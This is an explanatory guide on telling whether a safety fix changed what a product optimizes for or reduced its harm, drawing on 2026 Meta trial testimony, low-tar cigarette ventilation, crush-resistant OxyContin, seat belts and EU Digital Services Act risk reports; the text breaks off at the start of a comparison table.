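# How to tell whether a safety fix changed what a product optimizes for

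## What an optimization target is and where it sits in a product

An optimization target is the quantity that a company builds and tunes a product to increase. For a social media feed, it might be the minutes people spend in the app, how often they open it, or the clicks a model predicts. For a chatbot, it might be the ratings people give its answers. Engineers adjust such products all the time and check their adjustments against the target.

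A product's optimization target becomes a public issue when people say the product harms its users. The company often responds with added features, which are tools, limits, warnings or filters placed around the product without changing its target. These features may or may not reduce the harm, and the company may or may not have changed the target as well. US courts spent much of 2026 hearing evidence on both questions. Juries in Los Angeles, New Mexico, Tennessee and Oakland heard claims that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had built addictive apps or hidden harm to young users. Lee (2026) reported from the New Mexico trial, in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects the claim that the apps are addictive.

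### How a feed or a chatbot comes to maximize something

*Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design* (Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues, 2026), a primer for judges, describes a personalized feed as a loop. The platform collects data on what a user does, down to pauses and scroll speed. A model compares those data with patterns across millions of other users and predicts what this user will engage with. The platform orders the feed by those predictions. The user's reaction becomes new data, which changes the next predictions. Company staff choose few of the posts individually, but they choose the quantity the software uses to score each post.

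The score is usually a weighted sum. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) describes software that estimates the probability of each kind of engagement, such as a like or a share, multiplies each probability by a weight for how valuable that kind of engagement is, and adds up the results. "Optimizing for engagement" means having engagement terms in that sum. The weights can come from another algorithm or from people. *ReAlign* (2026) describes a system in which staff set them by hand according to business importance.

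These signals are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the one that matters. The company has no record of whether an evening on Instagram was worth it, so it logs minutes and taps. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) explains that behavior in a fast-moving feed mostly reflects quick emotional reactions, so a model trained on it learns what people react to, which can differ from what they would choose on reflection.

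Developers give a chatbot its target by collecting people's judgments of its answers and training it to produce answers that people would judge better. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats a feed as an engagement maximizer and extends the same framework to language models that optimize human approval. Like engagement, approval is a proxy, since people sometimes like answers that are bad for them.

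### Goals, launch rules and the ranking score

An auditor can find the target in three places: the goals managers state, the rules for deciding which changes to launch, and the quantity that the model's training or weights increase. These can differ, and much of the 2026 testimony about Meta is easier to understand once you know which one a witness means.

Managers' goals are the easiest to read and to rewrite. At a social media addiction trial in Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyer produced an email about raising time spent on Meta's apps by 12% over three years. The ABC program Good Morning America dates the email to 2016. Zuckerberg replied, "we changed that." He said he had decided that teams should not have specific time goals and should focus on utility and value, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*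 (2026). Jurors also saw later "milestones" for daily Instagram use to rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a proxy for whether people find the platform valuable.

A milestone can be a forecast or a goal, and the consequences for a team that misses it are better evidence of which it is than the wording of a slide. A former engineer testified in Oakland that pay depended on keeping users online (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). Kelly Stonelake, a former employee who is suing Meta, told Bansal that the company often framed growth goals as engagement, opens per day and time spent (Bansal, 2026, *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles*). Neither is neutral, but pay and planning records could confirm or refute both accounts.

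Launch rules sit one level down and set which test results are good enough for a change to reach everyone. The test is usually an A/B test, in which engineers give the change to a random group of users and compare them with the rest. A common rule names a metric that the change should raise, plus some guardrail metrics, which the change may not worsen beyond a set limit. A company could remove the time users spend from every planning document and still maximize it at this stage if its launch rules reject changes that reduce it.

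The same rules apply to safety features. A default is the setting a user has without doing anything, and an opt-in feature is off by default. According to Stanciuc's *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (2026), a former Meta data scientist told the Oakland jury that the company rejected a proposal to make Instagram's break reminder the default because of its effect on core metrics. This is one former employee's account. The legal news service MLex reported on August 24, 2026, that Meta's executives told the Tennessee jury the company had responded to concerns about teens' overuse by adding parental controls and time-management tools. Both accounts can be true, because the tool existed but, by the data scientist's account, a launch decision kept it from reaching nearly all the users it was meant for.

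The software maximizes the ranking score. Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, told the Tennessee jury, "Our algorithm is not tuned to maximize time spent," and said the company tunes it "to drive value for people" (MLex, August 21, 2026). To put value in a score, someone has to define it as a number. If that definition relies on how much people use the app, the score still rewards time spent. Zuckerberg's "basic assumption" was that people do more of what they find valuable.

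Lyons also gave a commercial reason. Ads lose value as a session goes on, Lyons said, because Instagram shows fewer of them and they become stale, while someone who drops in for a few minutes gets fresh ones. Taken at face value, this is a reason to prefer many short sessions to long ones, whereas Costello and colleagues make the usual argument that more time means more ads and more data for targeting them. Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told* recounts similar testimony from Instagram's top data scientist, who said the goal was more teen "sessions" rather than more raw time, though he admitted that time had been rising too. The state had evidence to the contrary. An August 19 report by MLex (2026) said internal chats among researchers "appeared to back" the state's claim that Meta knowingly designed features to maximize time. None of this testimony includes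 the actual weights, which an auditor has to get from the ranking formula.

### A worked example with three posts

Suppose a feed has three posts to show a teenager, and the software ranks them by predicted minutes of viewing. Suppose also, unrealistically, that someone can measure in points how much each post harms the teenager, and that the harm builds up at a constant rate as they watch.

| Post | Predicted minutes | Harm points |
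|---|---|---|
| Extreme-diet clip | 6 | 8 |
| Body-transformation clip | 5 | 5 |
| Friend's birthday video | 4 | 0 |

The feed shows them in that order. The company tries four fixes, one at a time. First, it adds a break reminder, which the user dismisses. Second, it adds a filter that removes any post with more than 7 harm points. Third, it caps use at 10 minutes a day. Fourth, it changes the score itself to predicted minutes minus half the post's harm points. The diet clip then scores 6 − 4 = 2, the body clip 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the birthday video 4 − 0 = 4.

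| Fix | What the user sees, in order | Minutes watched | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Diet, body, birthday | 15 | 13 |
| Break reminder | Diet, body, birthday | 15 | 13 |
| Content filter | Body, birthday | 9 | 5 |
| 10-minute cap | Diet, then 4 minutes of body | 10 | 12 |
| Harm penalty in the score | Birthday, body, diet | 15 | 13 |

Only the penalty changes the order of the remaining posts. The filter removes one post and leaves the other two ranked by minutes. The reminder and the cap don't change the ranking.

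The harm column shows that the filter reduces harm the most, even though it leaves the target unchanged. The cap removes a third of the minutes but only about 8% of the harm, because ranking by minutes happens to put the most harmful posts first here and the cap removes posts from the end of the list. The penalty doesn't reduce harm for a user who watches everything, but a user who stops after 10 minutes takes in about 6.3 points of harm, compared with 12 under the old order.

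The effect of the penalty depends on its size. If each point of harm lowers a post's score by a tenth of a point, the scores are 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0, and the posts stay in their original order. A company could truthfully announce that its ranking now accounts for harm, even though users would see no difference. A real feed also has more posts to show. When the filter removes the diet clip, the software adds another post, chosen by predicted minutes. If that is another body clip with 5.5 minutes and 6 harm points, it passes the filter, goes to the top, and brings total harm back to 11.

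### Two ways to write harm into the target

Write E for engagement and H for harm, both totaled over all users. A company that wants to take account of harm has two standard ways to do it:

- **A limit:** maximize E, subject to H ≤ L, where L is the most harm the company will accept.
- **A penalty:** maximize E − wH, where w is the weight, or price, on each unit of harm.

For a product at a single moment, a limit and a weight can lead to the same choice, because under standard mathematical conditions any given limit has a matching weight. The difference appears when the company is under pressure to grow.

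When a product has a limit L on harm H, added harm doesn't count against a change unless it takes the total above L. If harm is at 13 and the limit is 15, a change that adds a tenth of a minute of engagement and 2 points of harm is allowed, even though it gains little engagement for the harm it adds. Pressure to grow therefore tends to push harm toward the limit. Once harm reaches it, no amount of extra engagement makes more harm allowable, so the pressure shifts to raising L or measuring H in a way that gives a lower number.

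A penalty of 0.5 would block that change, since the change adds 0.1 to the score for engagement and subtracts 1 for harm. But it would allow a change that adds 3 minutes and 4 points of harm, which the limit would have stopped, because the score gains 3 and loses only 2. A penalty sets no ceiling on harm, which can keep rising as long as each step adds enough engagement to outweigh it. The penalty also weakens when engagement becomes more valuable to the company. If a minute becomes worth twice as much, maximizing 2E − 0.5H is the same as maximizing E − 0.25H, so the effective weight on harm halves without anyone editing w. In the three-post example, that is enough to lift the diet clip from last place into a tie for first.

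A negative term in a formula is not necessarily a harm penalty. The Center for Human-Compatible AI notes that platforms can put negative weights on signals of disapproval, such as a tap on Instagram's "See Fewer Posts Like This". *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) assigns negative rewards to patterns of use that predict poor long-term outcomes, but the purpose, according to its title, is to increase long-term engagement. Such terms may well improve a feed, but they count as H only if someone shows that they track the injury at issue.

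### Whether the target changed and whether the harm fell

In the three-post example, one fix reduced the harm while keeping the old target, and another changed the target but didn't reduce the harm. An audit therefore has to check separately whether the target changed and whether the harm fell. Remediation means a change that reduces the harm it was meant to reduce, and it can happen in either row of this table.

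| | Harm fell | Harm did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Target unchanged** | The filter removes the diet clip and nothing similar takes its place | Hardly anyone switches on the break reminder |
| **Target changed** | The penalty reorders the feed, and users stop before they reach the harmful posts | The penalty reorders the feed, and users scroll to the end anyway |

Low-tar cigarettes belong at the top right, since many smokers drew harder on them to get their usual nicotine.

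A court concerned only with injury might accept anything in the left-hand column, but the row still affects how long the result is likely to last. If the target is unchanged, every later round of tuning favors the posts that get the most minutes among those the filter lets through, so a good result this year needs to be measured again next year.

The bottom right cell is easy to overlook because a new target sounds like the deeper reform. Switching the target from minutes of use to number of sessions might help if the harm comes from people spending three hours on the product in an evening, but it could make things worse if the harm comes from checking the phone forty times a day or from notifications at night.

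Finding the target also doesn't settle the legal case. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bansal that nobody disputed that Meta sought engagement. The plaintiffs still had to show that Meta addicted its users and that this harmed them, in ways the law recognizes.

Lost engagement is weak evidence on both questions. In January 2018 Facebook said that changes to its news feed had reduced time on the site by roughly 5%, and Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, told investors that "our business is strong," as Fortune (2018) reported. The company was willing to give up some time on the site, at least for a while. To place that change in the table, an auditor would also need to know what the new ranking rewarded instead, and what happened to the people who had used the old one.

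## Trace how the product causes harm before looking at the fix

To find out what happened to a product's users, an auditor has to know which injury to look for and how the product could have caused it. It is best to write this down before reading the company's list of safety features. An auditor who starts with the list usually ends up checking whether each feature works as described, but a feature can work as described without preventing the injury.

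Half a page is enough to describe the harm pathway, which is the chain of causes from the product's design to the injury, and to name a measurement that would change if something broke the chain. Suppose parents complain that an app keeps their children from getting enough sleep. The pathway might be that a notification arrives at 11 p.m., the child spends an hour in the feed, and the child then gets up for school with an hour less sleep. The measurement would be hours slept on school nights. If the company then presents a bedtime reminder as a fix, it will probably report how many reminders it sent or how many minutes users spent in the app after 11. The number of reminders only measures the feature's activity. Late-night minutes are closer to the harm, but they would also fall if the child switched to a different app.

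Choosing the measurement before looking at the fix also stops anyone from picking one because it has improved. In the best-documented case of what can go wrong, US regulators let cigarette makers advertise a falling tar number for about forty years, while the tar that smokers inhaled did not fall with it.

### A machine that always takes the same puff

By the 1950s, researchers broadly knew how cigarettes cause lung cancer. People keep smoking because they are addicted to nicotine. The smoke that brings them nicotine also brings tar, the mass of other particles in smoke, which contains many of its carcinogens. Over decades, the tar causes lung cancer. The tar people inhale and the cancers they get are hard to measure brand by brand, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices US advertising, relied on a smoking machine instead.

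*Cigarette Design* (Kozlowski, O'Connor and Sweeney, 2001) describes the test. The machine takes a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute until the cigarette burns down to a set length. Tobacco industry researchers chose those puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s to compare the cigarettes of the day. Makers later sold brands that tested at roughly 7 to 15 milligrams (mg) of tar as "Light" and those below that as "Ultra-Light". Between 1968 and 1997, the sales-weighted average reading fell from 21.6 to 12.0 mg of tar and from 1.35 to 0.89 mg of nicotine.

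Some methods of lowering the machine's reading had little to do with what a person would inhale. Faster-burning cigarettes gave the machine time for fewer puffs. A longer paper wrap around the filter made the machine stop earlier, although a person could keep smoking the tobacco under the wrap. The most important change was the addition of vent holes, one or more rings of tiny perforations in the filter that let in air and dilute the smoke. Kozlowski and other researchers tested 32 US brands and found that air from the vents made up between 0% and 83% of the puff.

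A smoker can cancel the dilution by taking a bigger puff. If a share *d* of the puff is air, a puff of volume *V* contains (1 − *d*)*V* of undiluted smoke. To get as much smoke as before, the smoker needs a puff 1/(1 − *d*) times as large, which is an increase of *d*/(1 − *d*). For someone who would take the machine's 35 milliliters from an unvented cigarette, Kozlowski and colleagues give these figures:

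| Brand | Air in the puff | Puff that cancels the vents |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 13% | 40 ml |
| Marlboro Lights | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Lights 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

Across 32 studies, smokers' puffs averaged 43 milliliters and came 34 seconds apart. A puff that size nearly canceled the effect of the vents on Marlboro Lights, the best-selling light brand. Because smokers also puffed more often than the smoking machine, they drew about twice as much volume per minute as it did.

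This is compensation, a change in users' behavior that restores the exposure a fix was meant to remove. Smokers didn't have to plan it, because they were used to a certain dose of nicotine and smoked until they got it.

Nobody takes 206-milliliter puffs, so smokers of the most heavily vented brands needed another method, most commonly covering the holes. The vents sit 11 to 15 millimeters from the mouth end, within reach of lips and fingers, and most smokers didn't know they existed. Researchers disagree about how many people covered them. Kozlowski and other researchers examined tar stains and found signs of blocking on 58% of 135 Ultra-Light butts. Industry scientists tested for saliva and found at least partial coverage on 15% of 900 British smokers' filters, but saliva tests miss holes covered by fingers.

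The effect of blocking also depends on the brand. When smokers covered the vents of Now, a 1 mg brand, with their lips, the carbon monoxide in their breath rose by 6.7 parts per million, compared with 2.7 when the vents were open. Covering the vents of Marlboro Lights made no difference. *How Tobacco Smoke Causes Disease* (2010), a Surgeon General's report published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, states that smokers negated the vents by covering them with their fingers. But for the brands most people smoked, bigger and more frequent puffs better explain how smokers negated the vents.

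### What a smoker who keeps up the dose inhales

A smoker who compensates wants nicotine, but the same smoke also carries tar, and the ratio of tar to nicotine doesn't vary much for a given cigarette. If that ratio were exactly fixed, a smoker who doubled their nicotine intake would also double their tar intake.

Kozlowski and colleagues report that one cigarette yielded 4.4 mg of tar and 0.45 mg of nicotine on a smoking machine. When they taped all its vents shut, it yielded 0.98 mg of nicotine, almost exactly what a smoker used to about 1 mg per cigarette wants.

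| | Nicotine | Tar | Tar per mg of nicotine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official reading | 0.45 mg | 4.4 mg | 9.8 mg |
| Smoker's dose, if the ratio stayed fixed | 0.98 mg | 9.6 mg | 9.8 mg |
| Vents taped shut, as measured | 0.98 mg | 12.6 mg | 12.9 mg |

If the ratio of tar to nicotine stayed fixed, the smoker would inhale a little over twice the advertised tar. The measured amount is almost three times the advertised figure, because smoking a vented cigarette harder also produces more tar per milligram of nicotine.

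The same arithmetic works for the whole US market. Suppose a smoker got the average reading of 1.35 mg of nicotine from a cigarette in 1968 and still wanted that much in 1997, when the tar-to-nicotine ratio was about 13.5. This smoker would inhale 1.35 × 13.5 ≈ 18.2 mg of tar. The official tar reading had fallen by 44%, but this smoker's intake would have fallen by only 16%. Even that reduction assumes the ratio stays at 13.5, and a 19% rise would eliminate it. When R.J. Reynolds tested its Now brand with larger and more frequent puffs, the ratio rose by 32%, although with an experimental blend it rose by only 6%.

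Brands that the machine rated at 0.1 mg of nicotine contained between 8.7 and 11.2 mg in their tobacco, about as much as the average US cigarette at 10.2 mg.

### What happened to smokers' health

Early studies suggested that people who smoked filtered or lower-tar cigarettes got less cancer, and laboratory work supported this. In 1966 the US Public Health Service recommended a progressive reduction in tar and nicotine, and the FTC said it would generally allow tar claims if they came from its standard test. According to the CDC, the reasoning assumed that smokers wouldn't smoke more cigarettes or change how they smoked them. The officials' account of how cigarettes cause harm therefore left out how smokers would respond to the new product.

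Their expectations shrank slowly. By 1981 federal health officials were warning that switching to low-yield cigarettes would bring little benefit. In 1994 an expert committee still thought these cigarettes reduced cancer risk slightly, but it saw no effect on heart disease.

The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), known as Monograph 13, concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no demonstrated benefit to public health. Its contributors had to reconcile evidence that seemed to conflict. Many studies comparing groups of smokers had found lower lung cancer risk among people who smoked low-tar or filtered brands. But national lung cancer deaths had kept rising long after those brands took over the market, and changes in how many people smoked could explain the trend on their own. In two very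 large American Cancer Society studies run more than twenty years apart, smokers in the later study used cigarettes with much lower machine-measured yields but had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after researchers allowed for how much and how long they had smoked.

The monograph gives two reasons to distrust the comparisons between smokers. First, people often chose light brands because they worried about their health, and such people may have been more likely to quit or cut down later. If a study recorded smoking only at the start, the benefit of quitting would look like a benefit of the light cigarette. Second, many studies compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day. If switching to a weak brand makes people smoke more cigarettes, this comparison hides part of the harm of switching. In the first American Cancer Society study, those who switched did increase the number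 they smoked each day.

The monograph also put the burden of proof on anyone claiming lower risk, because smokers might rely on such a claim instead of quitting. It therefore found that nobody had shown a benefit, which is a little weaker than finding that there was none.

The more direct test is to look for the carcinogens in smokers' bodies. *Similar Uptake of Lung Carcinogens* (Hecht 2005) reports levels of two markers of carcinogen uptake in smokers' urine, along with cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Levels were the same in smokers of regular, light and ultralight cigarettes. Among the 149 people whose brands had a known tar reading, the reading didn't correlate with any of the markers. A urine test can't predict who will get cancer, but it shows, decades before death rates can, whether the fix interrupted the pathway.

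### What the makers knew

The US government sued the major cigarette companies for racketeering in 1999. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the companies in 2006, and the D.C. Circuit largely upheld her ruling in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). According to the circuit court's summary of the evidence, internal documents showed that the companies knew by the late 1960s and early 1970s that low-tar cigarettes were unlikely to help, because smokers compensated by taking in more smoke. For some time the companies had understood this better than the health authorities did.

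One of the clearest documents is a 1975 Philip Morris memo, which both the CDC and Kozlowski and colleagues quote. The company had found that Marlboro smokers who smoked Marlboro Lights took in as much smoke as before. Other documents concern cigarette design. Kozlowski and colleagues call a cigarette "elastic" if it produces a low machine reading but can give a smoker much more. A British American Tobacco scientist proposed making it "easier for smokers to take what they want" from a cigarette with a low machine reading. At R.J. Reynolds in 1994, researchers compared filters vented with round holes against filters vented with slots. Both produced a machine reading of 0.11 mg of nicotine, so a regulator who saw only the official readings could not have told them apart. With larger, more frequent puffs, the filters with holes gave 0.53 mg and those with slots gave 0.67 mg, although the difference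 didn't appear with another tobacco blend.

R.J. Reynolds (2010) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that "light" and "low-tar" had accurately summarized the readings from the official test. That is correct, but a true statement about a proxy can still mislead people about what the proxy stands for. The Court declined to hear the case. In 1974, a Philip Morris employee had argued that the company had no moral duty to tell the FTC about smokers who got more tar than advertised, since the federal health department obviously knew that people varied their intake. The employee was partly right, but the department could know that smokers varied their intake without knowing that they made up most of the difference.

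The government also lost on one point that matters for audits. Kessler found that it had not proved the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. The National Cancer Institute monograph describes company documents with many ideas for filters and treatments to remove particular toxins, none of which led to a product with a proven reduction in harm. The documents show that the companies had ideas, but proving that they suppressed a workable product takes evidence that the ideas would have worked and that someone deliberately dropped them for that reason.

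Kessler's remedy dealt mostly with what smokers believe and didn't require the companies to change their cigarettes. Her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* targeted claims that low-tar cigarettes are less hazardous, and required the companies to publish corrections, including one on how they had manipulated cigarette design to deliver nicotine. The companies appealed for years. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, the corrective advertisements ran in 2017 and 2018, and about 200,000 stores had to display signs from October 2023 until the end of June 2025.

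### The rules on vented filters

US regulation has mostly followed the same course. The FTC withdrew its guidance on tar claims in 2008. The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 barred makers from using "light", "mild" and "low" without permission, and Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. The act didn't ban the vents, but it let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set standards for how makers build cigarettes. In 2017 Min-Ae Song and colleagues, who linked vented filters to the rise of a type of cancer that forms deep in the lung, urged the agency to consider restricting or banning vents.

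In January 2025, the FDA made its best-known proposal under this power, a cap of 0.7 mg of nicotine per gram of tobacco. A cigarette with 0.7 grams of tobacco would then contain about half a milligram of nicotine, compared with the roughly 10 mg that Kozlowski found in US brands. Smokers couldn't get more than that from a cigarette, however hard they puffed. They could still buy nicotine in another form, so the proposal deals with compensation more completely than substitution.

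European Union rules have given cigarette makers a reason to add vents, because they cap tar at 10 mg per cigarette as measured by a machine that leaves the vents open. Fearon (2015), in slides for a tobacco science conference, describes ventilation as a design tool that helps cigarettes meet such limits. Philip Morris documents show that the company relied mainly on more ventilation to lower Marlboro's readings in Europe, and Kozlowski and colleagues report that Marlboros sold in Britain had about twice the ventilation of those sold in the United States. Canada's health department has a harsher test that blocks the vents completely, so they can't lower the reading. But the machine still takes the same puff from every brand, while people puff differently on different brands.

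### When users move to another product

Smokers undid the low-tar fix while using the same product. With OxyContin, a prescription painkiller made by Purdue Pharma, the fix mostly held, but many people switched to something else.

OxyContin tablets contain a large dose of the opioid oxycodone and release it over about twelve hours. Anyone who crushed the original tablet could snort or inject the whole dose at once, which made it popular with people who misused opioids and increased the risk of overdose. In August 2010 Purdue replaced the original with a tablet that was hard to crush and turned to gel in water. Purdue still sold the same drug, so in this report's terms the new tablet was an added feature.

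Theodore Cicero, Matthew Ellis and Hilary Surratt surveyed 2,566 people entering treatment for opioid dependence between 2009 and 2012, and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% before the change to 12.8% by 21 months after it. Over the same period, recent heroin use nearly doubled. The researchers also interviewed 103 people about the new tablet. About a quarter had found a way to defeat it, and two thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. The answers were self-reported and everyone in the sample was entering treatment, so the study shows that people switched drugs but doesn't measure how much switching added to deaths nationally.

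The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. If the new tablet pushed people toward heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common, and they did. In a 2017 working paper, they estimated that the new tablet could explain up to 80% of the threefold rise in US heroin deaths since 2010. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) looked at timing as well as place. They found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, heroin deaths began to climb the next month, and combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall. They estimated that for each death the new tablet prevented, one more person died from heroin.

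Wilson Compton, Christopher Jones and Grant Baldwin put less of the blame on the tablet. They argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016 that heroin use had started rising before 2010, and that cheap, pure and widely available heroin was a major cause. Florida also began closing clinics that sold painkillers freely at around the same time. A nationwide fall in heroin prices can't easily explain why deaths rose most in the states with the most OxyContin misuse. But heroin sellers may have expanded into those states because they had many potential customers. If so, the new tablet and the growing heroin supply both contributed to the deaths, and dividing the deaths between them is partly guesswork. The 80% is best read as an upper estimate, though it is much harder to doubt that many people switched to heroin.

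Purdue could point to studies showing that people abused OxyContin less after the change, particularly by snorting and injecting it. When the FDA put the evidence to outside advisers in 2020, most of them accepted that the new tablet had reduced those kinds of abuse, but they weren't persuaded that it had reduced overdoses. Both conclusions fit the data, so a company that defines the harm as abuse of its own product can report success while a health department counting opioid deaths sees none. The auditor's half page therefore has to name the injury without mentioning the company's product.

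### Seat belts, an added device that worked

Unlike these two cases, seat belts show that an added feature can work while a company goes on selling the same thing. Carmakers wanted to sell cars at a profit both before and after belts. They often resisted safety devices, and in 1983 the US Supreme Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag.

In a crash, the car stops and an unbelted person keeps moving until they hit the steering wheel or hit or go through the windshield. A seat belt stops that movement just before it causes an injury, so the belt works whether speed, ice or another driver caused the crash.

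The benefit is hard to measure because people who wear belts also tend to drive more carefully. Charles Kahane of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration dealt with this in a 2000 study by comparing drivers and front passengers in the same car. He used fatal crashes in which both, either or neither of them wore a belt. Since the two people went through the same crash, the differences in who died show the belt's effect. Kahane estimated that belts reduce the risk of death for front-seat occupants by 45% in cars and 60% in light trucks.

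Drivers could compensate too. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1975 that safer cars had led people to drive more dangerously, canceling the benefit and shifting some deaths to pedestrians. By the same formula we used for the vent holes, if belts prevent 45% of occupant deaths, the number of potentially fatal crashes would have to rise by 0.45/0.55, or 82%, to return occupant deaths to their previous level. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested Peltzman's idea in 2003 with data on belt use across US states. They found that belts saved fewer lives than the government's estimate implied, but found no significant evidence that wearing them made people drive more carelessly.

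For years seat belts did much less good than they could have, because few people wore them. The federal government required them in new cars from 1968, yet only about 14% of people used them in the early 1980s. New York passed the first state law requiring drivers to wear one in 1984, other states followed, and use reached about 90% by 2016. If wearers and non-wearers had the same crashes, a belt that cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45% would prevent about 6% of deaths at 14% use and about 40% at 90% use. The real gain is smaller, because people who refuse to wear belts tend to crash more, but most of it came from getting people to use belts that were already in their cars.

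Airbags work without anyone having to remember them, but the first ones inflated hard enough to kill some occupants. Makers built them that way because the federal crash test required a car to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. Airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. Most of the deaths involved cars from before 1998, when makers began fitting gentler bags under a revised rule. Airbags still saved far more people than they killed, but a total of lives saved wouldn't have shown the children's deaths, so the measurement has to cover the people most at risk from the device as well as the average user.

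### Questions to ask about any fix

The sellers kept their commercial aim in all these cases, so something else must explain why belts worked and vents didn't. Comparing the cases suggests what to ask about a fix once you have written down how the product causes harm.

| Question | Vented filters | Crush-resistant OxyContin | Seat belts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the fix act on a cause that the injury depends on? | Only at the machine's puff size | Yes for snorting and injecting, no for opioid dependence | Yes, for most crash injuries |
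| Can users undo it? | Easily, often without noticing | Some can | Yes, by not wearing it |
| Do they have a reason to? | Yes, addiction | Yes, addiction | Only discomfort or habit |
| Can they get the same harm elsewhere? | They have no need to | Yes, from heroin | Rarely |
| Does it protect people who do nothing? | It appears to | Yes, against crushing | No |

The cases differ most in whether users had a reason to get around the fix. Unbuckling a seat belt is as easy as covering a cigarette's filter vents, and in 1980 most people left their belts undone. But once the law got them to buckle up, few had any reason to seek out the danger the belt had reduced. Smokers and people dependent on OxyContin, however, wanted what the fix made harder to get. When a fix withholds something people want, an auditor should therefore expect compensation or substitution and plan to measure both. For example,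 a teenager who reaches a time limit on a social platform may dismiss it or open a second account.

These answers are predictions and can be wrong. Peltzman's prediction was reasonable, and so was the one health officials made in 1966. The company is often best placed to check, because it can watch people use the product before and after the change. Philip Morris had done that by 1975, a quarter of a century before Monograph 13, and kept the result in its files.

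## Get the records that can answer the question

Philip Morris kept its finding about Marlboro Lights in its internal files until lawsuits forced the company to release them. An auditor investigating a social media company needs similar records. The goals, launch rules and ranking formula from before and after the fix show whether the target changed. The company's experiments and measurements of users show whether the harm fell. The company holds nearly all of these records, so what an auditor can learn depends on how they can get access.

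| Route | Who can use it | What they get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act | Anyone | The company's account of its risks and safeguards | The company picks the numbers |
| Audits and researcher data access under the same Act | An auditor the company hires, and researchers | Potentially, internal data | Audits can skip whether a safeguard works, and companies resist researchers |
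| Discovery in US lawsuits | The parties and their experts | Emails, experiments and internal statistics | The public mostly sees excerpts |
| Voluntary ratings | A panel of experts | Documents the company submits | The company can leave things out |

### What Meta and TikTok told the EU

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission, which enforces those rules, added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list of these platforms in August 2026. Every year these companies must assess the risks their services create, including risks to children and mental health. They must also adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks.

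The most useful study of these reports is by Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, published by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. They compared the 2025 reports from Meta and TikTok with internal documents that had come out in US lawsuits. In the EU reports, both companies listed many safeguards, such as screen-time tools, parental controls and limits on what the feed recommends. They gave few numbers, and most of those were totals:

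- TikTok reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had used its filter for hashtags and keywords as of March 2025.
- Meta reported 4.6 million removals from Facebook under its child sexual exploitation policy in the first three months of 2025.
- Meta also reported 6.8 million removals under its policy on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and said it had found 98.9% of these itself.

To interpret the filter count, an auditor needs to know how many people could have used the filter. The Act's threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and 2.6 million is less than 6% of that. TikTok is well above the threshold, so the true share is lower. Even an exact share wouldn't show whether the filter works. If only 2% of users turned it on, but they were the people whom diet videos were making ill, the filter could be doing a lot of good. To find out, an auditor would need to see how many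 such videos those people watched before and after turning it on.

Removals are harder to interpret, because they rise both when a company gets better at finding harmful posts and when users upload more of them. The 98.9% doesn't help, because it is a share of the posts Facebook removed and leaves out those it missed. Facebook could truthfully report 98.9% whether users posted 7 million items that broke the rule and it missed 0.2 million, or they posted 68 million and it missed about 61 million. A better measure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to harmful posts, which a company can estimate by checking a random sample of views.

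A company can also make a safety tool look more successful by choosing which users to count. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in 2021 that more than 90% of teens who set the app's break reminder kept it on. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports that George Volichenko, the data scientist who testified in Oakland, said his team found that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had switched the reminder on and then taken the break. Both figures can be right, because Mosseri counted only teens who had already turned it on.

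The reports published in late 2026 have the same problem. TikTok reported labeling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated over a year, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, couldn't tell whether those were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. They also point out that the reports don't address whether the companies are keeping users safe.

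### What the companies had already measured

Chapman and Steinberg found that both companies had much better numbers than they gave the EU. The right-hand column below comes from plaintiffs' filings and reports by their experts, who cite internal documents.

| Safeguard or risk | In the company's 2025 EU report | In the litigation documents |
|---|---|---|
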